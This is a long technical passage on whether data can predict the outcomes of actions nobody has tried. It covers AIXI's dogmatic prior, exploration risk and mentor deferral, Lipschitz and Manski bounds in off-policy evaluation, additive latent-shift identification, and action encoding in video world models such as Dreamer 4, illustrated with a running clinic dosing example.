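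4. Let the agent follow $\pi$ and see a history $h$. Since $\nu$ has copied $\xi$ so far, $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$, and the posterior weight of $\nu$ is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\nu(h)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\nu(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},$$

 exactly what it was at the start.

5. Compare the agent's options. If it continues with $\pi$, both parts of the mixture give the same expected value, which is more than $\varepsilon$ by assumption. If it deviates, $\nu$ gives 0 and $\xi$ gives at most 1, so

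$$V(\text{deviate}) \le \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 < \varepsilon.$$

The agent therefore does what $\pi$ prescribes, and the same comparison applies at the next step. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threat has a probability of about 0.91 and deviating is worth at most 0.09. An agent whose current policy earns 0.2 per step would stay with it, even if another action would earn 1 per step forever.

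Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. Its main ingredient is a world like World B in the clinic example, which matches World A on every dose the clinic gives but punishes dose 10. Unlike in World B, the punishment in $\nu$ is permanent, so a longer future doesn't make a test more attractive.

In a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown payoffs, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI stick with any option whose expected reward isn't zero. In a task that rewards correct predictions of a binary sequence, it can make AIXI get only every third digit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter also show that, with a suitable choice of prior, a policy of doing nothing can get nearly the highest possible score on a well-known measure of intelligence that averages an agent's value over all computable environments.

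### Is the dogmatic prior too contrived to matter?

Leike and Hutter say that the language behind the dogmatic prior should count as unnatural. The theorem shows that some universal priors are bad, but it doesn't show that a sensible designer would choose one of them, and a natural universal prior may still be adequate.

"Natural" is hard to define. Requiring the chosen language and some reference language to have short translators into each other may not exclude the dogmatic language. Leike and Hutter calculate that a translator which runs the reference language's programs in the dogmatic language needs only about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ bits, or ten bits for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The translator in the other direction has to describe $\pi$, which takes few bits if $\pi$ is simple. Someone would also still have to choose the reference language.

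A prior need not be contrived to stop an agent from exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. The safe action always earns 1/2. The risky action either earns 0 forever or earns 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to the first possibility and spreads the other half over all possible dates, with later dates less probable. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

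At the start, a test is worthwhile because trying the risky action once, and keeping to it if it gives a reward, has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe. Suppose the agent tests the risky action at step 100 and earns nothing. The probability of "for ever" rises to 102/103. Another test would be worth at most about 0.455, so the agent returns to the safe action. Every later reward of 1/2 is equally probable under all the remaining hypotheses, so that probability never changes. If the risky action starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent loses half its possible reward from then on and never finds out.

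Nobody deliberately biased this prior against the risky action, and each decision was correct given what the agent knew. Only an outsider could see the agent's mistake. Cohen and colleagues, who designed the agent, say that giving up exploration can be reasonable when exploring is dangerous.

### False beliefs in games

Economists have studied the same situation in games, and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine named it self-confirming equilibrium in 1993. Each player does what is best given their beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs match everything that happens in play. The beliefs may still be wrong about what the others would do in situations that never arise.

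For example, a shopkeeper keeps her prices low because she thinks her only rival would undercut her if she raised them. In fact he would raise his prices too, and both would earn more. She never raises her prices, so she never sees how he would respond, and twenty more years of low prices would still fit her belief. This situation is not a Nash equilibrium, because that requires each player's strategy to be the best reply to the others' actual strategies, including their responses to moves that nobody makes.

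*The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes how the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used the merging theorem to conclude that players in a repeated game will eventually agree about the future course of play. The shopkeeper and her rival do agree about that, since both expect low prices to continue, but their agreement doesn't cover what would follow a price rise.

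In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove a similar guarantee for artificial Bayesian agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings, with a prior that covers all computable universes. Such agents approach an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, though not necessarily to the truth. Agents can get closer to a Nash equilibrium if they explore, as Leike proves for agents that use Thompson sampling.

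### Forced exploration and its price

In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one world at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then draws again. A clinic that gave World A a probability of 0.1 would draw it about once in ten rounds and give dose 10 in that round. The chance that it would not try dose 10 in 50 rounds is about 0.5%, and after the first few results it would be almost certain which world is real. BayesExp, another method, explores without regard to reward whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which shrinks over time.

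Both methods are asymptotically optimal in a weak sense, meaning that in any computable environment, the average gap between the agent's value and the best value still available to it shrinks to zero. AIXI has no such guarantee. If the agent can always recover from a mistake, it loses some reward along the way by exploring. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent can recover, through an assumption called ergodicity, which says that the agent can get from every state to every other.

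Without that assumption, the agent can be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent is certain to become optimal in every computable environment, then every event will either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. This includes the agent's own destruction. If the agent can no longer destroy itself, Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated, since a capable agent in the real world normally has some way of doing so.

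The proof reverses the dogmatic prior. Suppose the agent gives up on an action after trying it 20 times. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the 21st try. An agent that must do well in every computable environment can't ignore this possibility, nor the corresponding one after the 22nd try, so it never stops trying the action. If each attempt carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and its chance of surviving an endless series of attempts is zero.

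The result concerns the infinite future and gives no date by which the harm occurs. It also assumes that the true environment doesn't offer nearly maximal rewards forever, though Cohen and colleagues say that existing asymptotically optimal agents come to the same harm without this assumption. An agent that can rule out some environments in advance might avoid the harm, but ruling them out is another inductive bias. Asymptotic optimality is also a weaker guarantee than it seems, because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal once it does as well as the trap allows.

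Designers can avoid the danger by making an agent pessimistic about untried actions, but then its beliefs about them stay uncorrected. As a compromise, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

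The mentor need not be an expert, but must be someone who can be trusted not to cause a disaster. Mentee is therefore in the same position, for the actions it leaves to the mentor, as an analyst with data from a logging policy. If the mentor is a cautious doctor who never gives dose 10, watching the doctor will not change the odds between World A and World B. Mentee might still give dose 10 on its own, but only if its prior already favoured World A strongly enough.

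## Smoothness and additive structure as stated assumptions

A prior gives the clinic a single forecast for dose 10, but only if the clinic can say how probable World B is. A less demanding approach is to rule out some worlds by assumption, assign no probabilities to the rest, and report the lowest and highest recovery rates among them. Anyone who doubts the resulting interval can see which assumption produced it.

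### Knowing only the range of the outcome

The economist Charles Manski published the simplest bounds of this kind in 1990. They require only that the outcome lie in a known range. A recovery rate lies between 0 and 1, so the interval for dose 10, or any other untried dose, is [0, 1]. The bounds are more useful for a whole policy, because their width is the width of the range multiplied by the share of patients who get an untried dose. The earlier interval of 0.54 to 0.64, for a rule that gives dose 10 to a tenth of patients, is a Manski bound.

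Even this weak assumption helps bound a policy's average outcome. If the clinic had recorded the cost of treatment, which has no upper limit, giving just one patient in a thousand dose 10 would leave the policy's average cost without an upper bound. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (Cui and Li, 2025) makes the same point about treatment effects. If outcomes are unbounded, an average effect that includes people who could only ever have received one of the two treatments could be any real number.

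### A limit on how fast recovery can change

To get a narrower interval for a single dose, the clinic has to link that dose to the ones it has given. One way is to assume that recovery changes by at most $L$ per unit of dose. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition and $L$ the Lipschitz constant. If $m(d)$ is the mean recovery at dose $d$, the assumption is

$$|m(d)-m(d')| \le L\,|d-d'| \quad\text{for all doses } d, d'.$$

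Each recorded dose $d_j$ then gives an interval for the untried dose, namely the observed mean plus or minus $L$ times the distance. The untried dose has to satisfy all of these at once, so the bound is their intersection:

$$\max_j\,\{m(d_j)-L\,|d-d_j|\}\ \le\ m(d)\ \le\ \min_j\,\{m(d_j)+L\,|d-d_j|\}.$$

With $L=0.1$, dose 3 limits recovery at dose 4 to 0.6 ± 0.1, dose 2 limits it to 0.5 ± 0.2, and dose 1 limits it to 0.4 ± 0.3. The intersection is [0.5, 0.7]. For dose 10, the nearest record is seven units away and gives 0.6 ± 0.7, which covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

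| Assumption | Dose 2.5 | Dose 4 | Dose 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range only | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| $L=0.1$ | 0.55 | [0.5, 0.7] | [0, 1] |
| $L=0.2$ | [0.5, 0.6] | [0.4, 0.8] | [0, 1] |

The range of possible outcomes is much narrower at dose 2.5 than at dose 4 because dose 2.5 has a recorded dose on each side. With $L=0.1$, those two neighbours leave only one possible value.

These intervals are as narrow as the assumption permits. The lower and upper limits, each taken as a function of dose, change by at most $L$ per unit and pass through the three recorded means, so either one could be the true curve.

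In World B, the recovery rate falls by about 0.107 per unit after dose 4, so $L=0.1$ rules it out. But if recovery starts to fall at dose 3 instead, it can reach 0.05 at dose 10 with a slope of only 0.079, so the assumption still allows a disaster at dose 10.

Smoothness alone also can't show that an untried dose is better than the best recorded one. The lower limit is always some recorded mean minus a penalty for distance, so it never exceeds the highest recorded mean. With $L=0.1$ the clinic can be sure that dose 4 beats dose 1, but not that it beats dose 3. For that it needs an assumption about whether recovery rises or falls with dose. For example, if recovery never falls as the dose rises, dose 10 is at least as good as dose 3 and its interval is [0.6, 1]. But the clinic would then be assuming that the drug is non-toxic, which is what it wanted to find out.

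### Records can refute a value of L but not confirm one

The clinic's data give only a lower bound on $L$. Recovery rises by 0.1 from dose 1 to dose 2, which rules out $L=0.05$, since sampling error can't explain the discrepancy with a million patients. The smallest value that fits the records is 0.1.

The records don't show that 0.1 is large enough. If recovery collapsed between doses 3 and 4, $L$ would be far larger, but the three recorded means would be the same. Khan and colleagues recommend using the steepest slope in the supported region as a lower limit for $L$, and warn that the outcome may be much less smooth elsewhere. They say that choosing a value above that limit takes a subjective judgement about the problem. Even the most optimistic choice, $L=0.1$, doesn't help the clinic with dose 10, because it already gives [0, 1].

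### The choice of distance

The bound also depends on how the clinic measures the distance between doses. Pharmacologists often plot doses on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one unit. Dose 2 is then one unit from dose 1, dose 3 is 0.585 units from dose 2, and dose 10 is 1.74 units from dose 3. The steepest recorded slope on this scale is 0.1/0.585, or about 0.171 per doubling. If the clinic takes that as $L$, the result at dose 3 limits recovery at dose 10 to 0.60 ± 0.30, and the results at the other two doses don't narrow this range.

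Measuring dose in doublings instead of on the ordinary scale narrows the interval for dose 10 from [0, 1] to [0.30, 0.90], which excludes both World A (0.96) and World B (0.05). The clinic treated no new patients and used the smallest $L$ its records allowed on each scale, so the whole difference comes from the choice of scale. A pharmacologist may have good reasons for choosing doublings, but the three recovery rates don't provide one.

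A distance is harder to choose when there are many variables. Khan and colleagues note that most points in a space with very many dimensions are far from each other, which makes the bounds loose. When a variable is categorical, such as a diagnosis, the average outcome may differ so much between categories that only a large $L$ is plausible.

### Smoothness from one patient to another

So far the assumption has linked one dose to another. Khan and colleagues mainly study a different assumption, that the outcome of a given action changes smoothly with the situation. Suppose a neighbouring clinic gives dose 3 only to patients under 80, and 60% recover at every age up to 79. A tenth of its future patients will be 85 and the rest under 80, and the clinic wants to predict the recovery rate if everyone gets dose 3. Knowing only that the rate at 85 lies between 0 and 1 puts the policy's value between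 0.54 and 0.64, as before. If recovery changes by at most 0.01 per year of age, the rate at 85 lies between 0.54 and 0.66, and the policy's value between 0.594 and 0.606.

In general, patients differ in many ways, and the records contain estimates for thousands of them. Khan and colleagues first estimate the contribution of the supported patients with standard methods. They then find the worst case for the rest by giving each patient $i$ an unknown mean outcome $t_i$ and solving a linear program:

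$$\min_{t}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{unsupported}}\pi_e(X_i)\,t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad |t_i-t_j|\le L\,d(X_i,X_j)\ \text{ and }\ t_j=\hat\mu(X_j)\ \text{for supported } j.$$

Here $X_i$ describes the patient, $\pi_e(X_i)$ is the probability that the new policy takes the action, $d$ is the chosen distance and $\hat\mu$ is a model of the outcome fitted where there is support. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the upper bound.

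With 10,000 patients this program has about 50 million constraints, but nobody needs to solve it numerically. The answer for the lower bound is

$$t_i=\max_{j\ \text{supported}}\{\hat\mu(X_j)-L\,d(X_i,X_j)\},$$

the same formula as for the doses. The unsupported patients also constrain each other, which might have complicated matters. But a bound that reaches patient $i$ by way of another unsupported patient has travelled at least as far as the direct one, by the triangle inequality, so it is never tighter. Khan and colleagues prove that with enough data the result converges to the best bound the assumption allows.

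The mean squared error shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/(k+2)}$ for $k$ patient characteristics, and no method can do substantially better. With eight characteristics, cutting that error by a factor of ten takes about 100,000 times as much data. Manski's bounds need only ten times as much data for the same reduction, since they don't require a model of the outcome.

### Two tests with known answers

Khan and colleagues tried the method on two real datasets in which they could hide actions and then check the answer. The first has 1,299 labelled records of yeast, each with eight measurements and one of four classes. An action is a guess at the class and earns 1 if it is right. The logging policy guessed according to the probabilities from a logistic regression but never made a guess with a probability below 0.05. The new policy used the same probabilities without this cutoff. The table shows how often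 the interval, with a margin of 0.01, contained the new policy's true value.

| Assumption | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L=1$ | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| $L=2$ | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| $L=3$ | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| $L=5$ | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| Range only | 75% | 96% | 99% |

The zeros arise because the fitted model was steeper than $L=1$ allows, so the linear program had no solution. The row for $L=2$ is more worrying because an analyst with 5,000 samples would have had no reason to doubt that limit, which the fitted model respected in 99.5% of runs. With 10,000 samples, the model respected it in only 10.6%. This is probably because the software penalises steep curves, and the penalty has less effect as the data grow. If so, the refutation of $L=2$ depended partly on a default setting.

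The remaining values of $L$ are not very restrictive either. At $L=5$, two records that differ by 0.2 in a single measurement may have success rates that differ by 1, so knowing one rate puts no limit on the other.

The second test used an hour of visits to the Yahoo front page in May 2009, when the site chose its featured article at random. Khan and colleagues kept 10,086 of the 16,628 visits, as if the site had never shown its weaker articles to users who scored 0.5 or less on a measure correlated with clicking. They then asked what would happen if the site lowered that cutoff, and could compare their answer with a direct estimate from the full randomised sample.

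At cutoffs of 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4, the new policy lacked support for 16.8%, 10.8%, 7.0% and 4.3% of the data points, respectively. With $L=1$, the intervals were narrower than Manski's by 73.5%, 79.1%, 83.7% and 91.5%. The usual approach, trusting the fitted model everywhere, overestimated the click rate, and did so by more at the lower cutoffs. For the larger values of $L$, the intervals consistently overlapped with the 95% confidence interval from the randomised visits, which is encouraging, though overlap is a fairly lenient test.

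Both tests withheld actions from only some situations. Every article had been shown to somebody, and every class had been guessed for some yeast record. Khan and colleagues treat each action separately, so the maximum in the formula is taken over people who received that same action. If nobody has received the action, the bound falls back to the range. Assuming smoothness across patients can extend a dose's results from 79-year-olds to 85-year-olds, but nobody has received dose 10, so it has no results to extend.

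Predicting the outcome of an untried action therefore requires an assumption that relates it to actions already tried. Khan and colleagues mention work by Samuel Higbee and by Manski that makes such assumptions, including a paper by Manski on choosing a dose when efficacy and toxicity both increase with the dose. The Yahoo data would have allowed a similar assumption. Each article came with five descriptive numbers, so an analyst could have measured the distance from a new article to the old ones and assumed that click rates vary smoothly with that distance.

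### How large would L have to be?

Since nobody can establish $L$, Khan and colleagues suggest starting from the decision. Suppose Yahoo would adopt the cutoff of 0.3 only if at least 4.5% of visitors clicked. The lower bound on the click rate is at least 4.5% as long as $L$ is at most 0.5. The site's managers can then discuss whether $L$ is plausibly that small, which is easier than coming up with a value for it.

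*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (Ma, Huang and Namkoong, 2025) turns this idea into a procedure. Analysts often discard people whose probability of treatment is close to 0 or 1, because a few of them can dominate the estimate. The average effect then no longer covers everyone. Ma and colleagues keep the ordinary confidence interval for the people who remain and compute a worst-case interval for those discarded, under a Lipschitz assumption with constant $L$. They raise $L$ until the study's finding no longer holds, then compare that value with the slopes in the well-supported region.

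For the comparison, they compute the slopes between each supported person and all the others, then take a chosen percentile of that person's slopes, such as the 80th or 95th. The benchmark is the largest of these percentile values. They use a percentile instead of the steepest slope because noise can produce a few extreme values.

Ma and colleagues tested this on a 1988–89 experiment in Pennsylvania that offered unemployed people bonuses for finding work. Because the experiment was randomised, they knew the true difference between two groups, about −0.2 in the logarithm of time unemployed. From 539 participants they built artificial datasets in which some people had only a 0.5% to 3% chance of treatment. As overlap got worse, the interval from the standard trimming method moved away from the true effect and no longer contained it. The worst-case interval contained the effect among the discarded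 people when $L$ was set at the 80th percentile.

In their simulated example, however, the 80th percentile ($L$ of about 5) wasn't enough, and coverage became reliable only at the 95th ($L$ of about 14). They could tell because they knew the true effect, but a real analyst has to pick a percentile without knowing it, and must assume that the unsupported region resembles the supported one. The procedure seems very useful for finding fragile conclusions. If a finding fails at a value of $L$ well below the slopes already in the data, nobody should rely on it. If the finding holds, that is weaker evidence, because the slopes outside the data may be steeper.

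Others change the question to one they can answer from the records. Cui and Li allow for hidden confounding as well as missing overlap, and study an average effect that weights each person by $e(1-e)$, where $e$ is the person's probability of treatment, so someone who could never have received the treatment gets a weight of zero. Bao and Schomaker (2025), in *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, move each person to the nearest dose with good support among similar people. They apply this method to children with HIV in Zambia and Uganda, whose blood concentrations of the drug efavirenz were mostly between 1 and 3.5 milligrams per litre.

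At the clinic, every patient's weight for dose 10 would be zero, leaving no one to average over. The method of Bao and Schomaker would return 0.60, the recovery rate at dose 3. That is the correct recovery rate if the clinic aims for dose 10 and stops at the nearest dose it has used, but reading it as a forecast for dose 10 would be a serious mistake.

### Building a new action from old ones

When a new action combines old ones, an assumption about how their effects combine can give an exact prediction where smoothness gives a wide interval. Suppose switching off gene 1 raises some property of a cell by 2, and switching off gene 2 lowers it by 1. Nobody has switched off both together. If the effects add up, doing so raises the property by 1.

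Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be 1 if the gene is off and 0 if it is on, and let $y_0$ be the value in an untouched cell. A model that also allows the genes to interact is

$$y = y_0 + 2a_1 - a_2 + \gamma\,a_1a_2.$$

In every recorded experiment at least one of the genes was on, so $a_1a_2=0$ and $\gamma$ has no effect on the data. If each gene can perform the other's function, switching off both may be far worse than the sum of the effects of switching off each one alone. With $\gamma=-6$ the combined effect is −5 instead of +1, and all the records stay the same.

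If the laboratory has never switched off a third gene, additivity does not help predict the effect of doing so. The effect would appear in the equation as $w_3a_3$, but $a_3$ is zero in every record, so $w_3$ cannot be estimated from the records.

Additivity also lets the laboratory infer the effect of a single action from a combination. If switching off gene 1 alone had an effect of +2 and switching off both genes had an effect of +1, the laboratory could infer an effect of −1 for switching off gene 2 alone, which nobody has tried. Predicting a new action's effect therefore depends on whether some weighted sum of the tried actions, each measured relative to a baseline, equals the new one.

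### The additive latent shift theorem

The sum +1 assumes that effects add on the scale the laboratory happened to use. Effects that add on one scale generally don't add on another. At the clinic, for example, a straight line in recovery rates predicts a rate of 1.30 at dose 10, while a straight line in log-odds predicts 0.96. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions the data can determine the right scale.

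They describe each experiment by a vector $a$ that lists which genes are off, or how much of each drug the cells received. The experiment shifts some hidden variables $Z$ by $Wa$, where $W$ is an unknown matrix, and an unknown function $f$ turns the result into the measurements $X$:

$$X = f(Z + Wa).$$

The theorem assumes that $f$ is smooth and invertible, that $Z$ has a normal distribution, and that the number of hidden variables is known. The tried experiments must also be diverse enough to shift $Z$ in every direction. Let $a_0$ be the baseline experiment and $a_1,\dots,a_M$ the others. If

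$$a_{\text{new}}-a_0 \in \operatorname{span}\{a_1-a_0,\dots,a_M-a_0\},$$

then the data determine the whole distribution of measurements under the new experiment.

The proof first shows that any two models that fit all the tried experiments have the same hidden variables, up to a rotation or reflection. The span condition means that the new shift is a weighted sum of shifts that both models have already matched, so the models' versions of the new shift also differ only by that rotation or reflection. Each model's function $f$ undoes this difference, so the two models make the same predictions.

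One example in the paper has two hidden variables and three genes. Experiments on the first two genes are diverse enough to determine the hidden variables completely. The effect of acting on the third gene still can't be predicted, because its vector, (0, 0, 1), is not a combination of the vectors for the first two, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Knowing exactly how a cell responds to shifts isn't enough to work out which shift an untested gene would cause.

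To predict the effect of an untested gene, we can describe each gene by several numbers, taken from the literature, other data or a pretrained model, and assume that the shift is linear in those numbers. von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example with the descriptions (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1, 1) and (1.2, 0.8, 0.8, 1.2), where the third equals the first plus 0.2 times the second. On the laboratory's simple additive scale, the first two genes have effects of +2 and −1, so the third gene's predicted effect is 2 − 0.2 = +1.8. If another database had described the third gene as the second plus 0.2 times the first, the prediction would have been −1 + 0.4 = −0.6. We cannot tell which description is right from experiments on the first two genes.

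Doses satisfy the span condition trivially, since a dose is a single number and 10 − 1 is 4.5 times 3 − 1. Whether the effect of dose 10 can be predicted therefore depends only on whether the hidden shift stays proportional to the dose. World A has this kind of structure, because its log-odds rise by the same amount per unit of dose, but World B doesn't.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, but in practice a computer has to learn $f$ from the hidden values that occur in the sample. In a simulation, von Kügelgen and colleagues tested their method on two untried pairs of genes. One pair shifted the hidden variables to a place that another experiment had already reached, and the prediction was accurate. The other pair shifted them mostly outside the training data. The method found the correct shift but didn't fully reproduce the measurements, even though the theorem covers this case. On real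 gene data, the method did about as well as its linear version.

### When the untried action produces familiar intermediate states

Another assumption concerns what happens between the action and the outcome. Suppose recovery depends on the concentration of the drug in the blood, and patients on the same dose reach very different concentrations. Someone on dose 3 who breaks the drug down slowly may reach the concentration typical of dose 10. The clinic has then seen the effect of that concentration without ever giving dose 10.

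Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, work out when such reasoning is valid. In their model the action $A$ changes an intermediate state $Z$, which determines the outcome $Y$. The analyst sees $Z$ only through measurements $X$:

$$Z = M_0A + V,\qquad X = g_0(Z),\qquad Y = \ell(Z) + U.$$

The main conditions are:

- The action is independent of the noise terms $V$ and $U$, as it would be in a randomised trial. $V$ and $U$ may depend on each other, so hidden factors can affect both the state and the outcome.
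- The average effect of the action on the state is linear.
- The noise $V$ can take any value, so that every state is possible under every action.
- Different states always produce different measurements.

Under these and some technical conditions, the data determine the average outcome of any action, however far it is from the actions tried. The function $\ell$ can have almost any smooth shape, so recovery could rise with concentration and then fall sharply.

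The measurements $X$ are essential because, as Saengkyongam and colleagues prove, two models of this form can agree on the average outcome of every tried action and disagree on untried ones. A clinic that records only doses and recoveries still cannot tell World A from World B. Blood samples may distinguish them, because in World B the slow metabolisers on dose 3 would already show signs of toxicity.

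How much this helps depends on how much concentration varies among patients on the same dose. Suppose concentration equals the dose plus normally distributed noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4, about 4% of patients on dose 3 have a concentration above 10. If it has a standard deviation of 1, about one in a trillion do. The theorem holds in both cases because the noise can take any value, but in the second case the clinic would in practice never see such a patient.

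Saengkyongam and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data that met the assumptions. In one experiment, the average outcome followed a wavy curve, and an ordinary neural network trained on actions and outcomes failed outside the training range. Their method extrapolated almost perfectly when the training actions ranged from −1.2 to 1.2, but less well when they ranged only from −0.2 to 0.2. In another experiment, with up to ten action variables, they trained on values between −1 and 1 and tested on values between −3 and −1. Their method's errors were much smaller than the neural network's and close to those of a version given the true hidden states.

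### Thresholds, interactions and new mechanisms

The smoothness assumption fails at thresholds. Suppose the drug overwhelms the liver just above dose 4, and recovery falls from 0.69 to 0.05 within a tenth of a unit. Allowing for that drop requires an $L$ of at least 6.4. But $L$ applies everywhere, so the interval for dose 3.1 would then be [0, 1] too, and the clinic could no longer narrow down recovery even at doses right next to the recorded ones. It could use a small $L$ below dose 4 and a large one above, but only if it knew roughly where the threshold was.

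A threshold can also make the model that uses blood concentrations fail. The clinic can check that concentration rises in proportion to dose from 1 to 3. But if the enzymes that remove the drug become saturated at dose 5, the concentration at dose 10 will be much higher than the straight line predicts, so the forecast will use the wrong part of a correct curve.

Additivity fails when actions interact. A laboratory can test for interactions by trying pairs of actions, but 100 genes make 4,950 pairs, so it will usually try only a fraction of them. A test can show that one pair is not additive, but it doesn't settle whether the untested pairs are. Similarly, a steep slope between two doses refutes a small $L$ without confirming a larger one. A more cautious laboratory could assume that no interaction is larger than 1 in either direction, and its forecast for genes 1 and 2 together would then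 be anything from 0 to +2. Von Kügelgen and colleagues regard it as an open question how to model interactions in a principled way and still extrapolate.

New mechanisms are harder to guard against because data from the actions already tried may show no sign of them. For example, an impurity in the tablets might harm patients at high doses, regardless of the drug's concentration in their blood. The outcome would then depend directly on the dose, which the model of Saengkyongam and colleagues rules out, and a blood test for the drug wouldn't reveal the problem.

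None of these methods gives a forecast for surgery, because surgery has no place on the dose scale, and the missing forecast at least warns the clinic. The clinic loses that warning once someone describes all treatments by a common list of numbers, such as cost and days in hospital. Surgery then has a distance from dose 3 and might even lie in the span of the recorded doses, so the formulas will return a recovery rate for it.

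## Learned world models asked about actions outside their training data

A neural network trained to predict the results of actions returns a prediction for any action it accepts as input, even though the person training it never has to specify $L$ or a distance, as they would for a Lipschitz bound. Researchers call such a network a world model if it predicts what happens next from a situation and an action. Many recent world models predict video. Given a few frames from a robot's camera and a series of motor commands, they generate the frames the camera would record if the robot carried out the commands. Engineers hope to train and test robots inside these models, which requires predictions for commands that no robot has carried out in that scene.

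### What the training loss leaves out

A training example consists of a situation $x_i$, the action $a_i$ that someone took, and the result $x_i'$. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce its average error. With squared error, and with the examples grouped by action, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|f_\theta(x_i,a_i)-x_i'\|^2=\sum_a\frac{N_a}{N}\times(\text{average error on examples of action } a),$$

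where $N_a$ is the number of examples of action $a$. If nobody took an action, $N_a$ is zero and its term drops out, so the loss is the same whatever the network predicts for it.

Real systems use more elaborate losses. Dreamer 4, from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), compresses each video frame into a set of numbers and adds noise to them. The network then learns to recover the original numbers from the noisy ones, using the earlier frames and the actions. But training still measures the error only on recorded frames.

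What a network predicts for an action absent from its training data therefore depends on how its designers built and trained it, including how they encoded actions. Dreamer 4 uses a table of learned vectors for keys and other categories, and a linear map for continuous quantities. Suppose the clinic trained two world models on the same records, one with each encoding. The model that treated doses as categories would never train its table entry for dose 10, so its forecast for that dose would depend on the entry's random initial values. The model that treated dose as a number would encode dose 10 on a straight line with doses 1, 2 and 3, and its later layers would turn that encoding into some forecast.

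Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniAction*, measured how much the action encoding matters. They trained the same pretrained video model on the same 40,000 clips with three different encodings. The first drew each action as an image, such as an arrow for a push. The second supplied the action as separate tokens, and the third, their own method, tied the tokens to positions in the video. They then kept the first frame of a clip, changed the action, for example by reversing a push, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the generated motion followed the new action. In that order, the encodings scored 0.60, 0.16 and 0.76 for pushes, and 0.29, 0.07 and 0.41 for hand movements. The encoding made a large difference even though this was a fairly mild test, since both pushes and hand movements were in the training data.

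A network can also fit its data while ignoring the action entirely. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *World Models Dream of Success* for records that contain only one action, $\pi(x)$, for each situation $x$. For any predictor $f(x,a)$, the predictor $h(x)=f(x,\pi(x))$ ignores the action and has the same loss. Expert demonstrations may come close to this condition, because an expert tends to act the same way in a given scene. Xu and colleagues note that the proof doesn't show that trained networks do ignore actions, since the networks may learn something from similar situations in which the expert acted differently.

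### Known controls in a new place

Dreamer 4 provides the strongest positive result. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building with blocks. Most play takes place in the Overworld, which has forests, deserts and oceans. The game also has the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks, and the End, which has yellow blocks and black towers.

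For this experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained the model on video from the Overworld, the Nether and the End, but included mouse and keyboard records only for the Overworld. In clips from the other two, a single learned vector took the place of the actions. They then gave the model real clips from the Nether and the End, with the player's actions, and had it generate the next 16 frames.

They compared these frames with the real ones on two measures. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, is

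$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\text{mean squared pixel error}},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible pixel value. It is measured in decibels (dB), and a gain of 10 means that the squared error is ten times smaller. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of the two images, and equals 1 if the images are identical.

The model reached 76% of the PSNR and 80% of the SSIM of a model trained with all the actions. These percentages appear to be on a scale where 0% is the score of a model trained with no actions and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them. For instance, if those two models scored 20 and 25 dB, 76% would mean 23.8 dB, and a squared error about a third larger than that of the model trained with all the actions.

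This result is impressive, but it tests a fairly mild form of "never tried". The controls were familiar, and players had used them in the Nether and the End. The training data included video of what followed and lacked only the record of which keys the players pressed. The model could learn from the Overworld which key makes a player walk, and from the unlabelled video what walking through the Nether looks like. That video seems to have been essential, because a model trained without any Nether video did poorly there.

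Combining the two also requires that a key does the same thing in both places. Minecraft's designers made that true for walking, but not for everything. For example, using a bed lets a player sleep in the Overworld but causes an explosion in the Nether. A model could get this wrong and still score almost as well on average over ordinary play.

Hafner and colleagues also varied the amount of labelled video. With 10 hours of recorded actions, the model reached 53% on PSNR and 75% on SSIM, and with 100 hours it reached 85% and 100%. They conclude that world models absorb most of their knowledge from unlabelled video. Such video can help with actions that have been filmed but not labelled, but none exists for actions that nobody has ever performed.

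### Predicted success for actions that fail

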